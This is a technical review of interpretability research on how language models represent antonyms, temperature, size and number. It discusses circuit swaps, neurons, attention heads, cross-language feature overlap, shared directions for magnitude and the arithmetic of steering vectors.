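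### Why swapping "small" for "hot" doesn't reveal a scale

The swap from "small" to "hot" is good evidence that the circuit is modular. If Haiku had memorised each sentence and its completion separately, we would not expect heat features from an English prompt to combine with antonym features in a Chinese one and produce the right answer. The model's concept of "small" is therefore largely independent of the language and of the operation performed on it.

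But the swap does not show whether small and large lie on a line, because it replaces a size with a temperature. This changes the attribute without changing the position on either scale. A model could pass all three tests by storing a list of pairs, such as small–large, hot–cold and true–false, if each entry had a language-independent label and a separate component translated the answer. Such a list would not place tiny below small, or warm between lukewarm and hot.

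A test for a scale would have to change the degree while keeping the attribute. Suppose the first coordinate stands for the topic of size and the second for the position on the scale, with small at (2, −3) and large at (2, 3). Flipping the sign of the second coordinate on the word "small" should then make the model answer as if the prompt had asked for the opposite of "large". Setting it to zero should give a medium size, which has no obvious antonym. If the model instead had independent features for small and large, a negative amount of small would not have to mean large.

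The circuit also shows why token choice matters when collecting activations for a scale direction. At the word "small", the features represent the size the model has just read. At the end of the prompt, they promote words for "large", which the model is about to write. An average of last-token activations from "the opposite of small is" could therefore land nearer the large pole, even though every prompt mentions only "small".

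### A temperature neuron in Llama

Individual neurons can also respond to an attribute. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports an antonym test on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that analyzes MLP neurons instead of learned features. The 54 prompts ask for the opposites of "big", "small", "fast", "slow", "hot" and "cold" in nine languages. For each neuron and prompt, an attribution score estimates how much the neuron contributed to the five most likely next words. The score is the neuron's activation multiplied by the output's sensitivity to that activation, in a simplified copy of the model.

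To find neurons for a property such as temperature, the analysis compares each neuron's scores on prompts with and without that property. It uses the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen temperature prompt has a higher score than a randomly chosen prompt without that property. A value of 0.5 is chance. Values near 0 are as informative as values near 1, because they mean the neuron's contribution is reliably lower on temperature prompts.

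Hundreds of neurons strongly encoded the language, and tens encoded the concept (one of the six words, in any language) or the attribute (size, speed or temperature). Language neurons appeared throughout the model, with many in the last layers. Concept neurons were in the early and middle layers, and attribute neurons appeared only in the middle. The automatic description of one early neuron includes both German "kalter" and Spanish "fria".

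The clearest temperature neuron is number 13885 in layer 14, whose description is about the unit °C. It contributed more on each of the 18 temperature prompts than on any of the 36 others. The table also includes a size neuron from layer 14 and a neuron in a later layer whose description is about heat and temperature.

| Neuron | Attribute | AUROC for the attribute | AUROC for each word |
|---|---|---|---|
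| Layer 14, 13885 | Temperature | 1.000 | hot 0.852, cold 0.948 |
| Layer 14, 2801 | Size | 1.000 | big 0.968, small 0.832 |
| Layer 19, 5652 | Temperature | 0.000 | hot 0.099, cold 0.101 |

The values for the individual words show whether a neuron distinguishes the poles. There are nine prompts about "cold" and 45 others, of which 36 are about size or speed and nine are about "hot". Neuron 13885 always scores higher on cold prompts than on the 36, which contributes 36/45 = 0.8 to its AUROC for "cold". The rest depends on how cold compares with hot:

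AUROC for cold = 0.8 + 0.2p

where p is the probability that a cold prompt has a higher score than a hot one. A neuron with no preference would have p = 0.5 and an AUROC of 0.9 for both words. The actual value of 0.948 gives p = 0.74, so the neuron contributes somewhat more on cold prompts but a good deal on both. Neuron 5652 contributes negatively on temperature prompts, and by the same reasoning it barely distinguishes hot from cold.

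These are therefore attribute neurons, not signed scales. Neurons in this model can take positive or negative values, and the analysis treats the two signs as separate features. The negative side of neuron 13885 responds to both hot and cold prompts. A perfect signed neuron, whose contribution was positive for cold, negative for hot and zero otherwise, would have an AUROC of 1 for "cold", 0 for "hot" and 0.5 for temperature as a whole, so a search by attribute would miss it.

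At least one neuron, number 9062 in layer 22, switches sign between poles. It contributes through its positive side on prompts about "big" and through its negative side on prompts about "small", with an AUROC of 0.889 for each. But its descriptions mention only words such as "about" and "as". It is also fairly late in the model, and the two kinds of prompt need different answers, so it may have more to do with choosing the output word than with representing size.

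The antonym task makes such cases hard to interpret because every prompt involves both poles, one in the question and the other in the answer. For example, neuron 5654 in layer 26, whose description is about high temperatures, accounted for an average of 3.82% of the output score on prompts about "cold", where the answer is "hot", but only about 0.6% on prompts about "hot". A neuron that responded to "cold" both as a question and as an answer could look like a temperature neuron. The °C description makes this explanation less likely for neuron 13885, but a better test would use sentences that mention only one pole, along with words such as "warm" and "lukewarm".

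The evidence that Llama uses its temperature neuron is less direct than the evidence from Haiku's swaps, because the antonym results are attribution scores, which estimate a neuron's effect from a linear approximation. An intervention, such as switching the neuron off and observing how the answer changes, would measure the effect directly.

### The relation "opposite of"

A component for opposites need not represent degree at all, since even "true", which has no degrees in ordinary logic, has an opposite.

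The Llama search found no single neuron for the antonym relation, although a similar search on questions about US state capitals had found an important neuron for capitals that was active on every prompt. The AUROC comparison couldn't identify an antonym neuron because it needs prompts that don't ask for an antonym, and all 54 do. One neuron in layer 19 has a description about duality or contrast, but its average contribution to the size prompts was 0.00%.

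This is weak evidence that Llama has no component for opposites. Like the method used on Haiku, the attribution method holds the attention pattern fixed. If Llama's antonym neurons worked mainly by redirecting attention, as those features in Haiku seem to, the method would underestimate their effect. The relation might also be spread across many neurons, or be in the attention layers, which a search over MLP neurons does not cover.

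Each attention part consists of several heads. A head determines which earlier tokens to draw on and transforms the information from those tokens before adding it to the residual stream. The transformation is a fixed matrix, so researchers can test it without running the model on a sentence. They take the vector for "hot" after the model's first stage of processing, multiply it by the head's matrix, and convert the result into scores for possible output words. If the head turns words into their opposites, "cold" should score highest.

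Antonym heads appear in 11 of 13 open models with 70 million to 3 billion parameters. This count comes from judging the pattern of scores for 108 words by eye. The best head in Pythia-1B gives the expected antonym a little over 60% of the time, and some of its misses are reasonable, such as "soft" for "loud" where the list expects "quiet". Antonym heads also turn "true" into "false", which requires no scale. In the other two models, the best heads seem to promote related words of any kind, including synonyms as well as antonyms. Pythia-1B also has a head like this, which links "north" to "east" and "west" as well as "south".

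In the matrices of the antonym heads, the largest eigenvalues are mostly negative. An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix only stretches, shrinks or reverses, and its eigenvalue is negative if the matrix reverses it. This suggests, but does not prove, that the heads reverse a position on a scale, turning hot into cold by changing the sign of one coordinate.

Two separate detectors would produce the same pattern, however. Suppose that hot is (3, 0) and cold is (0, 3). A head can turn each into the other by swapping the coordinates:

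(a, b) → (b, a)

Swapping the two coordinates leaves the direction (1, 1) unchanged and reverses (1, −1), so the swap has eigenvalues 1 and −1. A head that keeps a topic coordinate and flips the sign of a position, turning (2, 3) into (2, −3), has the same eigenvalues. The negative eigenvalues are therefore consistent with both a temperature line and a pair of detectors. An attempt to isolate the reversed directions and manipulate them was also inconclusive.

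A head with the right matrix might rarely draw on the relevant word, so its effect in use needs a separate test. One test is to give the model a list of antonym pairs and measure how well it predicts the second word of each. In two of the four models with the strongest antonym heads, replacing the output of the highest-scoring head with its average value damaged these predictions more than doing the same to any other head. This evidence is informal, but together with the features in Haiku it suggests a plausible mechanism in which antonym features direct attention to "small" and a head converts it to "large". Confirming this would require tracing the features and the head in the same model.

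Recognising that two words are opposites is a different task from producing a word's opposite. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, gave three models sentences such as "The word happy relates to sad". They trained linear probes to tell antonyms from synonyms, more general terms, more specific terms and unrelated words. At the best layer, the probes recognised 98% of antonym pairs in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 74% of synonym pairs. In the much smaller GPT-2 and Pythia-70M, they recognised 73% and 68% of antonym pairs.

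They then selected the 256 sparse autoencoder features with the largest weights in a Llama probe for antonymy. Adding these features to the representations of unrelated word pairs increased the share that the probe classified as antonyms by 79 percentage points, excluding the "unrelated" option. Removing them from real antonym pairs changed the probe's label from correct to incorrect in 62% of cases. Random sets of the same size had less than a tenth of the effect.

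But Diera and Scherp measured the effect on the probe, not on the words the model produced. They had chosen the features for their large weights in the probe, so a large effect on the probe is unsurprising. The result shows that a fairly small set of features carries enough information to recognise opposites, but not that the model uses these features to find "cold" when someone asks for the opposite of "hot". The probes may also have picked up on spelling, since some English antonyms, such as "happy" and "unhappy", differ only by a prefix.

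### How much do languages share?

Outside the antonym task, Lindsey and colleagues estimated how much Haiku uses the same features across languages. They took paragraphs on many topics, with French and Chinese translations, and recorded which features were active anywhere in each version. For each pair of translations, they divided the number of features active in both by the number active in at least one. If two texts each have 60 active features and share 40 of them, their overlap is 40/80, or 0.5.

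The overlap was highest in the middle layers and much lower at the beginning and end. It was also greater in Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between Chinese and the other two languages, which use a different script. The baseline was the overlap between unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages.

Harrasse and colleagues found a similar pattern in small models they trained on five languages. They scored each feature by how evenly its activity was spread across the languages, from 0 (active in only one) to 1 (equally active in all five). The scores peaked in the middle layers of their 12-layer models. Llama 3.2 1B showed the same rise and fall, but their 4-layer models did not.

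Models can develop features shared across languages without translating everything into English first. Harrasse and colleagues trained a model on equal amounts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese and no English, and the middle layers again had the most multilingual features. English still has an advantage in Haiku, where the features that promote "large" affect the English word more directly than its translations, which depend more on additional language-specific features.

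The overlap measure has a problem, however. Jermyn and Gurnee (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, a set of preliminary notes from Anthropic's interpretability team, report that the overlap between translations rises with the length of the text. Part of such a rise could be purely statistical. Suppose that every feature activates at random on 1% of tokens, regardless of meaning. If q is the probability that a feature activates at least once in a text, the expected overlap between two texts of the same length is approximately

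q² / (2q − q²) = q / (2 − q)

For 10 tokens, q is about 0.10 and the overlap is 0.05. For 100 tokens, q is about 0.63 and the overlap is 0.46, a ninefold increase in overlap without any shared meaning.

Jermyn and Gurnee considered two explanations. Spurious activations, or features unrelated to meaning, might dominate the measure. Or the model might build up a fuller understanding as it reads, one that is more similar across languages. To separate the two, they compared the first sentences of English paragraphs with the first sentences of their French translations, then did the same for the last sentences. Last sentences are no longer than first ones on average, so spurious activations should affect both comparisons equally. The last sentences overlapped more between English and French than the first sentences did.

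Unrelated paragraphs had the reverse pattern, with more overlap between first sentences than between last ones. Jermyn and Gurnee take both results as support for the idea that the model's understanding is richer later in the text. Writing conventions might explain some of the second result, since opening sentences tend to introduce a topic and may resemble each other because of it.

The same model gives a different overlap figure for a longer text, so whichever explanation is right, the raw figure does not measure the share of concepts that two languages have in common. Comparisons between languages or layers are more reliable when the texts are the same length and there is an unrelated baseline. The count of 20 shared features out of 27 is also hard to generalise because it comes from one very short prompt and from groups of features already labelled multilingual.

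Swapping in heat features from an English prompt changed the model's answers in French and Chinese. The swaps don't depend on any measure of overlap, and they would work just as well if most of the model's other features were specific to one language. They support the view that the one model tested shares representations of the concepts and operations in the experiment across three languages, but they don't show how much languages share in general.

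A preprint on negation, *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026), provides similar evidence from other models. A direction taken from English examples could reverse the polarity of sentences in all four languages tested. Adding the direction succeeded in 48 to 100% of cases, and removing it succeeded in 77 to 99%. In two Gemma 3 models and Qwen3.5-9B, adding it worked at least 93% of the time in the non-English languages. However, a shared direction for "not" does not necessarily lead from hot to cold, because negating a word differs from replacing it with its opposite. Soup that is not hot may be lukewarm.

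## Evidence from comparisons between domains: is there a shared direction for "more"?

A model that uses much the same concept of "hot" in English, French and Chinese might also use one concept of "more" for heat, size and number. If a single direction represented "more" for all three, a probe trained to predict size could also predict temperature without further training, and adding a vector that made the animals in a story bigger would also make the weather hotter.

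### A theory about brains

The idea comes from research on animals and people. *Magnitude Representations in Williams Syndrome* traces it to Meck and Church, who found that rats applied what they had learned about the number of events in a sequence to its duration, and vice versa. They suggested that animals represent both as the same kind of mental magnitude. In 2003, the neuroscientist Vincent Walsh extended this into A Theory of Magnitude, proposing that one system, mainly in the parietal cortex, handles time, space and number. He argued that such a system helps to control action, because acting successfully requires combining all three.

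*Compatibility between Physical Stimulus Size and Left-right Responses* explains that, under Walsh's theory, magnitudes should influence each other in a consistent way, so that bigger, faster or brighter in one domain goes with bigger, faster or brighter in another. *Space and time bisection in schizophrenia* describes the theory as covering dimensions that people can experience as "more than" or "less than". Temperature fits that description, but the theory is mainly about time, space and number, so applying it to heat is an extension.

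The evidence from people is mixed. *Gradient Organization of Space, Time, and Numbers in the Brain* lists imaging studies in which tasks about time, space and number activated overlapping brain regions. But one region can contain several codes, just as one layer of a model can. *Independent adaptation mechanisms for numerosity and size perception* reports that people adapt to number and to size independently, which counts against a common sense of magnitude. *Dissociations and interactions between time, numerosity and space processing* describes a patient who was severely impaired at judging time but processed number and space normally. Numbers still affected how the patient perceived time, so the researchers concluded that the three share only part of a system.

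Van Opstal and Verguts (2013), in *Is there a generalized magnitude system in the brain?*, also raise a conceptual objection by asking what common metric could relate the loudness of a tone to the duration of a stimulus or the meaning of a digit. This is a serious problem for a common unit but less so for a common direction, because a model could put louder and longer at the same end of one line without specifying how many decibels correspond to a second.

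For a language model, we also have to decide which pole counts as "more". For size, it is clearly large. For temperature, physics suggests hot, but English speakers just as readily call a freezer "much colder" than a fridge. A model might have a feature for extremes that responds to "boiling", "freezing", "colossal" and "microscopic". Size and temperature would share that feature, but it would not be a direction for "more", because such a direction has to put "boiling" and "colossal" at one end and "freezing" and "microscopic" at the other.

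### Shared direction and shared arrangement

Two domains can have the same internal organisation without sharing a direction. The table gives made-up coordinates for four descriptions of water, and two possible sets of coordinates for the matching thermometer readings.

| Water | Coordinates | Reading | If the direction is shared | If only the arrangement is shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| icy | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 1 °C | (1, 1, 5, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 1) |
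| cool | (4, 1, 0, 0) | 15 °C | (4, 1, 5, 0) | (0, 0, 4, 1) |
| warm | (7, 5, 0, 0) | 35 °C | (7, 5, 5, 0) | (0, 0, 7, 5) |
| boiling | (7, 10, 0, 0) | 100 °C | (7, 10, 5, 0) | (0, 0, 7, 10) |

The distances between items are the same in all three sets of coordinates. Icy is 3 from cool, cool is 5 from warm, and icy is about 10.8 from boiling. The matching readings are exactly the same distances apart.

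The directions differ, however. Subtracting the coordinates of icy from those of boiling gives a step of (6, 9, 0, 0). If the domains share a direction, the step from 1 °C to 100 °C is also (6, 9, 0, 0), and the cosine between the two steps is 1. If they share only an arrangement, the second step is (0, 0, 6, 9), and the cosine is 0.

In that case, a probe that measured warmth along the water direction would give 0 for every thermometer reading. Steering would also fail, because adding the icy-to-boiling step to 1 °C gives (6, 9, 1, 1), which is further from 100 °C than 1 °C was.

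A shared arrangement could still be useful to a model, because a later layer could compare the domains with one fixed linear map. For example, a map that copies the first two coordinates into the last two would turn "boiling" into "100 °C" and "cool" into "15 °C". Psychologists call this kind of correspondence a second-order isomorphism. Shepard and Chipman introduced the term in 1970. They pointed out that the mental representation of a square need not be square, but it should be closer to that of a rectangle than to that of a green flash.

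### Water and thermometer readings

In *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026) tested for both kinds of sharing in the instruction-trained version of Gemma 2 2B. They built a vector for each of 18 water words, 131 Celsius readings and 251 Fahrenheit readings. Each vector was the difference in means, over 72 prompts, between continuations that expressed the concept and continuations that did not. The water texts contained no numeric temperatures, and the thermometer texts contained no water words.

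They arranged the water words from colder to warmer in three series: the phases of water from ice to steam, kinds of precipitation, and water from icy to boiling. They assigned each word a temperature reading, such as −10 °C for ice and 35 °C for warm water. They then took every step from a colder word to a warmer one within each series, 49 in all, and matched each with the step between the two words' readings.

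They compared arrangements by applying representational similarity analysis to the steps, with the cosine between two steps as the similarity measure. In the made-up example, the step from cool to warm has a cosine of 0.6 with the step from icy to cool and 0.8 with the step from warm to boiling. The thermometer readings give the same values in both columns, so the rank correlation is 1 whether or not the domains share a direction. The cosine between a water step and its matching temperature step tests for a shared direction.

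The results at layer 10 were as follows.

| Measure | Celsius | Fahrenheit |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between arrangements | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Average correlation after shuffling | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Correlation that 5% of shuffles exceeded | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Average cosine between matching steps | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Average cosine between water steps | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Average cosine between temperature steps | 0.24 | 0.17 |

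Shuffles that assigned the words to the wrong temperatures still gave a correlation of about 0.3, because steps that share an item are related in any domain. For example, if the vectors for three items are perpendicular and equally long, two steps that start from the same item have a cosine of 0.5, and a step that begins where another ends has a cosine of −0.5 with it. Both domains contain this pattern, so the chance baseline for the correlation of 0.62 is about 0.3 rather than zero. The correlation was still far above chance at this layer and at each of the other eight layers tested.

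Matching steps in the two domains were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine below 0.09 at every layer. Cowley and colleagues conclude that the model relates the domains mainly through their arrangement, and that they share no single temperature direction.

Even within each domain, steps toward warmer temperatures pointed in quite different directions. Cowley and colleagues think this is probably because the items lie on a curve, but the result could be similar if temperature followed a straight line and the items also differed in other ways. For example, the step from ice to fog also replaces a solid with a mist, and the step from 8 °C to 55 °C also replaces one numeral with another. These differences would lower the cosines between steps even if every step contained the same movement toward "warmer".

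### What a cosine of 0.07 leaves open

The same reasoning applies to the comparison between water and thermometers. Suppose every step had a length of 1 and consisted of a temperature component that was the same in every step, plus an unrelated remainder. Matching steps would have a cosine of 0.07 if the shared component had a length of about 0.26, because 0.26 × 0.26 is about 0.07. That component would be small compared with the remainder.

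Averaging many steps would bring it out, as averaging antonym pairs does. Suppose that the cosine between a water step and a Celsius step averaged 0.07 over all pairs, including those that don't match. If we scale every step to length 1 and average the steps within each domain, the cosine between the two averages would be

0.07 / √(0.18 × 0.26) ≈ 0.3

Here 0.18 and 0.26 are the squared lengths of the average steps, which follow from the average cosines within each domain. The result would be lower if steps that don't match are less similar than steps that do, which may well be the case. But Cowley and colleagues report cosines only for individual steps, and these do not rule out a modest shared direction for "warmer".

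They also looked for shared features with a sparse autoencoder from Gemma Scope. "Boiling water" and "100 °C" shared none of their 20 strongest features, and neither did "steam" and "105 °C". The overlaps they did find involved general features. For six of the seven descriptions from icy to boiling water, the description and its temperature reading shared a feature for temperature variations and measurements. Five frozen forms of water shared a feature for winter weather and clothing. The temperature feature looks like an attribute feature.

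The absence of a shared feature for "very hot" is weaker evidence. The water texts were short scenes, while the thermometer texts were brief templates such as "The reading comes to 100 °C." Features for scenery or numerals could easily outrank a shared temperature feature and keep it out of the top 20.

The thermometer vectors were also poor at steering, which is another reason for caution. Cowley and colleagues had another language model score the steered text from 0 to 2 on how well it expressed the concept while remaining fluent and relevant. Depending on the layer, the water words averaged 1.09 to 1.70, the Celsius readings 0.19 to 0.50 and the Fahrenheit readings 0.12 to 0.34. Many individual readings had no effect at any strength. The agreement in arrangement remained significant without the weakest fifth of the word–temperature pairs, so it doesn't depend on the worst vectors. But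 the vector for 55 °C has a less clear meaning than the vector for snow.

Some of the agreement could come from how the numerals are written. In Celsius, the readings matched to ice, hail, snow and frost have a minus sign, and those matched to boiling water and steam have three digits. Vectors that reflected only the form of the numeral would therefore separate the extremes from the middle, as the vectors for the water words may do for other reasons. The agreement was just as strong in Fahrenheit, where none of the matched readings is negative, but this is only a partial check because the hottest readings still have three digits. At the earliest layer, before the model had done much processing, the correlation was already 0.56 for Celsius and 0.60 for Fahrenheit.

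### Size and importance

Cowley and colleagues also compared size with importance, which comes closer to testing for a shared "more" direction. They matched nine degrees of size, from "microscopic" to "colossal", with nine degrees of importance, from "trivial" to "momentous". English uses size as a metaphor for importance, as in "a big decision", but the texts used each word literally, and the instructions for writing about one scale never mentioned the other.

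The arrangements again agreed more than chance would predict at all four layers tested. Unlike the temperature experiment, this one also gave clear evidence of a shared direction. Matching steps at layer 10 had an average cosine of 0.23, whereas 95% of shuffles gave 0.12 or less. We would expect a cosine this far above the chance threshold if the scales shared a small component. Cowley and colleagues describe matching steps in their metaphor experiments as pointing in almost unrelated directions, which is fair in the sense that one vector could not replace the other.

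That component could reflect the English metaphor, or the way the texts express degree, rather than a general code for "more". Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote the texts, and when it was not told each word's neighbours on the scale, it described both "sizable" and "colossal" things as "massive". The final instructions named the neighbours to prevent this, but emphatic language may still have been more common at the upper end of both scales.

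Comparing size with temperature would help separate these explanations. If the model has a general direction for "more", the two scales should share it, whereas a metaphor that links size to importance should not give them a shared direction. Cowley and colleagues did not make this comparison or test any other pair of unrelated scales.

The lack of such a test also limits what their evidence shows about arrangement. On most ordered scales, neighbouring items are more alike than distant ones, so the arrangement of water words might match that of prices or ages almost as well as that of temperatures. Shuffling the labels destroys the order, so it shows that the order matters but not that the match is specific to temperature.

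However, order cannot explain every match, because the vocabularies of argument and war also matched and have no obvious order. A match between ideas and food disappeared at layer 10 once a single pair with an ineffective vector was removed, and only two of ten pairs of professions matched. When Cowley and colleagues compared the vectors themselves instead of the steps between them, the ordered pairs (water with temperature and size with importance) still matched at every layer in Gemma, but argument with war and ideas with food did not. We would expect this if order made arrangements easier to match.

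The temperature and size results also held in OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct and Qwen3-32B at every layer tested, so they are probably not peculiar to Gemma. But all three models were given the same texts, so an accidental pattern in those texts could have affected the results in all three.

Cowley and colleagues acknowledge they have not shown that any model uses the shared arrangement. They suggest that it lets a model make comparisons with little computation, and they cite one known case from a counting task, in which attention heads align two separate curves before comparing positions on them. Showing the same for water and thermometers would require finding the components that perform the comparison.

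### One number in several tasks

The direction for "more" may vary even within a single kind of quantity. In *The Representational Geometry of Number*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) studied how BERT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5-7B and a version of Qwen2.5 further trained on mathematics represent the numbers 1 to 9 in different tasks. Their test sentences included "I have a total of 3 apples" for quantity and "The number after two is three" for order, with others for comparison, arithmetic, odd and even numbers, and primes.

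The method used to compare arrangements, Procrustes analysis, shifts, rotates and uniformly rescales one set of points to fit another as closely as possible, then measures the remaining mismatch. The average mismatch between tasks was about 0.010, compared with 0.077 to 0.273 after shuffling the numbers. The arrangement of the numbers was therefore much the same from task to task.

The directions used for this arrangement seemed to change from task to task. In the mathematical Qwen model, Hu and colleagues found the directions along which activations varied most in one task and measured how much of the variation in another task lay along them. The share was less than 20% for most pairs of tasks but higher for closely related ones, at 36 to 42% for the tasks of giving the number after and the number before.

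They then looked for linear combinations of each task's main directions whose values rose and fell together across tasks. The correlations were typically 0.80 to 0.90, so linear maps could relate most of the tasks. Sentences about odd numbers and primes aligned less well with the rest.

This is the pattern in the last column of the made-up example, with the same numbers in place of water and thermometer readings. It makes a single direction for "more" across number, size and heat less plausible, since there seem to be several for numbers alone. But the evidence is not conclusive. The overlap measure counts all variation between activations, including differences between the sentences, so low overlap doesn't show that the direction for magnitude itself has changed. High correlations are also easy to get with many directions and few examples, and each task has only about 45 activations, from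 five sentences for each of nine numbers. A more direct test would train a probe for magnitude on "3 apples" and check whether it could still order the numbers in "the number after two".

### The same length in different units

If a model had a common scale for magnitude, we would expect it to use that scale for the same physical quantity in different units. But Cacioli had already found that a model represents durations in different units as less similar than their values would suggest. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues, 2026) examined how seven Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models answer questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?"

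The correct answer depends on two differences, one between the numbers and one between the units. With base-10 logarithms and lengths in metres, they are

(log 110 − log 1.2) + (log 0.01 − log 1) ≈ 1.96 − 2 = −0.04

110 cm has the larger number, but 1.2 m has the larger unit. The total of these two contributions is slightly negative, so 1.2 m is longer. The models were accurate when the total was far from zero and much less accurate when it was close to zero.

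To find out what the models relied on, Sasaki and colleagues tested how well different sets of cues predicted the strength of a model's preference for one answer. The table shows the share of the variation in this preference that each set explained for Qwen3-4B-Base on metric lengths. In the close questions, the longer length was at most about 1.6 times the shorter.

| Cues | All questions | Close questions |
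|---|---|---|
| Exact difference between the two lengths | 0.690 | 0.022 |
| Both lengths on a shared scale | 0.692 | 0.035 |
| Exact number difference and exact unit difference | 0.712 | 0.063 |
| Which number is larger and which unit is larger | 0.817 | 0.763 |

On close questions, the true lengths barely predicted the model's preference, whereas which length had the larger number and which had the larger unit predicted it well. A model that converted both lengths to metres and compared them would not behave this way. However, the exact differences in number and unit predicted the preference little better than the lengths on a shared scale did, so much of the advantage comes from using only which number and which unit is larger.

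Sasaki and colleagues then trained a method to find the parts of the activations that corresponded to the number difference and the unit difference. They replaced these parts with values from other questions and checked whether the answer changed as predicted. This worked better at every layer they report than doing the same for both lengths on a shared scale. The shared-scale version still beat chance, so the models seem to represent a common length scale to some extent but depend on it less. Each part had 512 dimensions, so the results don't show that either difference has a single direction.

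The questions covered only length and mass. Temperature would be a harder test because converting Celsius to Fahrenheit requires adding 32 as well as multiplying. In Cowley and colleagues' experiments, both units matched the arrangement of water words, but this does not mean the model represents 35 °C and 95 °F in the same place or can reliably identify them as equal.

### Context moves each word differently

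A shared direction for "more" would also have to apply to different things. Making soup hotter and making weather hotter should shift the activations for "soup" and "weather" in roughly the same way. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, tested a more general version of this idea on about 1,000 words in 23 models with up to 32 billion parameters. They placed each word in a neutral prompt, "Thinking of the following concept", and in five others that drew attention to aspects such as its sensory properties or the feelings it evokes. A word's displacement is the difference between its activations in the neutral prompt and in one of the others.

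The direction along which displacements varied most accounted for only 7 to 15% of their variation. The differences between words were partly systematic. Concrete words moved in more similar directions than abstract ones, and words with many close neighbours in meaning moved less. Similarities between displacements in one model also helped to predict the displacements of new words in another model, far better than shuffled similarities did.

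Hu and colleagues take this as evidence against treating the effect of context as one vector. But the displacements they measured also seem to have a good deal in common. The mean squared angle between each displacement and the average direction was 0.43 to 0.75 squared radians, so a typical displacement was about 38 to 50 degrees from the average. Unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are about 90 degrees apart. Principal component analysis normally subtracts the average before measuring variation. If it did so here, the figure of 7 to 15% describes only the variation left after the common part was removed.

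A single vector may therefore be a fair approximation for many words but miss much of what happens to each one. None of the five prompts changed a thing's size or temperature, so the figures for a change such as hot to cold soup could be quite different.

### An axis that judgements do share

The evidence for a shared direction is better in evaluation. Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, asked Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct whether it supported or opposed a range of value statements, such as "Abortion should be a legal option." At layer 28, the activations varied most along a direction that accounted for 26% of their variation and correlated at 0.89 with the model's decisions.

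Adding the same direction to the activations also made the model rate news headlines as more positive and favour the positive word in pairs such as "correct" and "incorrect". It had no significant effect on neutral pairs such as "apple" and "banana". It also pushed the model toward accepting or rejecting factual claims, and the model often produced false reasoning to support the answer. Lu and colleagues call the direction the valence–assent axis because it appears to represent both what is good and what the model accepts as true. They found similar effects in eight models from four families.

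Some of their evidence is weaker than it sounds. They found axes for the pleasantness of words and the truth of simple statements about alphabetical order, and report that projections onto these axes have correlations of 0.964 and 0.995 with projections onto the value axis. Projections can correlate this highly even when the directions are different. For example, if three statements have activations (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), their projections onto (1, 0) and (0, 1) are identical, so the correlation is 1 even though the two directions are perpendicular. The steering results are better evidence because they show that a vector from one kind of judgement can steer another.

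Lu and colleagues found the axis at the last token before the answer, so it might represent a readiness to say yes rather than goodness or truth. They varied the answer format, using different letters for values and headlines as well as ratings from 0 to 9, so the axis is not tied to one answer word. A readiness to say yes also doesn't easily explain the preference for positive words, because the model was choosing between two words after a meaningless string of Xs. A general tendency to approve could still explain much of the other evidence.

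Whichever description is right, there are reasons to expect a model to share more between different kinds of evaluation than between heat and size. Judgements of many kinds end in a choice between accepting and rejecting, so a model can use the same later components for all of them. Lu and colleagues compare this with a theory of human choice in which the brain converts different rewards to a common scale to weigh them against each other. People often have to weigh the quality of a meal against its price, but they rarely have to compare how hot one thing is with how large another is.

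Ordinary text probably contributes to this axis too, and Lu and colleagues suggest that models learn it from language in which truth, value and agreement go together. Goodness is also the strongest component in human ratings of words and in the token embeddings of the Gemma 3 models. Heat and size have no comparable link, since large things are not generally hotter than small ones, and a model that treated them as one quantity would make worse predictions about both.

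An evaluative axis, such as one for assent, could still make heat and size appear to share a direction. If a researcher asks "Is the soup hot?" and "Is the dog large?" and collects activations just before the answer, the hot and large examples will be the ones answered "yes". The difference in means for each scale will include the direction for assent, and the two differences will have a positive cosine even if the model represents heat and size separately. Asking "Is the soup cold?" and "Is the dog small?" equally often would break the link between the pole and the answer.

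## Evidence from steering: what changes when a direction is added or removed

Steering and ablation test whether a vector that points from cold to hot affects what a model writes. Related interventions have shifted token embeddings along antonym axes, moved numerals along a magnitude direction, and swapped features for "small" with features for "hot". Each had at least some effect on the model's answers. Most steering experiments concern sentiment or character traits, and there is little direct evidence on size and temperature.

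### The choice between "large" and "small"

Steering replaces an activation h with h + αv, where the size and sign of α set the strength and the pole.

The effect is easiest to calculate at the last layer. The model has a vector of output weights u for every word, and a word's score is the dot product of its weights with the activation. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The odds of one word against another then depend only on the difference between their scores:

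ln (P(large) / P(small)) = (u_large − u_small) · h

Replacing h with h + αv adds α(u_large − u_small) · v to the right-hand side. This amount is the same in every sentence and changes sign when α does.

For example, suppose the first coordinate of an activation stands for the topic of size and the second for the position on the scale. The vocabulary has only three words, with output weights of (1, 1) for "large", (1, −1) for "small" and (0, 0) for "old". After "The box is", the activation is (0, −0.5), which favours "small".

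| Vector added | New activation | large | small | old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, −0.5) | 19% | 51% | 31% |
| Scale, (0, 1) | (0, 0.5) | 51% | 19% | 31% |
| Scale reversed, (0, −1) | (0, −1.5) | 4% | 79% | 18% |
| Topic, (2, 0) | (2, −0.5) | 25% | 69% | 6% |

Adding the scale vector raises the log-odds of "large" by 2, and subtracting it lowers them by 2. But the probability of "large" was low to begin with, so it rises by 32 percentage points when the vector is added and falls by only 15 when it is subtracted. Unequal changes in probability therefore don't show that one pole is weaker.

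Adding the vector for the topic of size also makes "large" more likely, but does not favour "large" over "small". A researcher who measured only the probability of "large" could mistake this vector for one that points from small to large.

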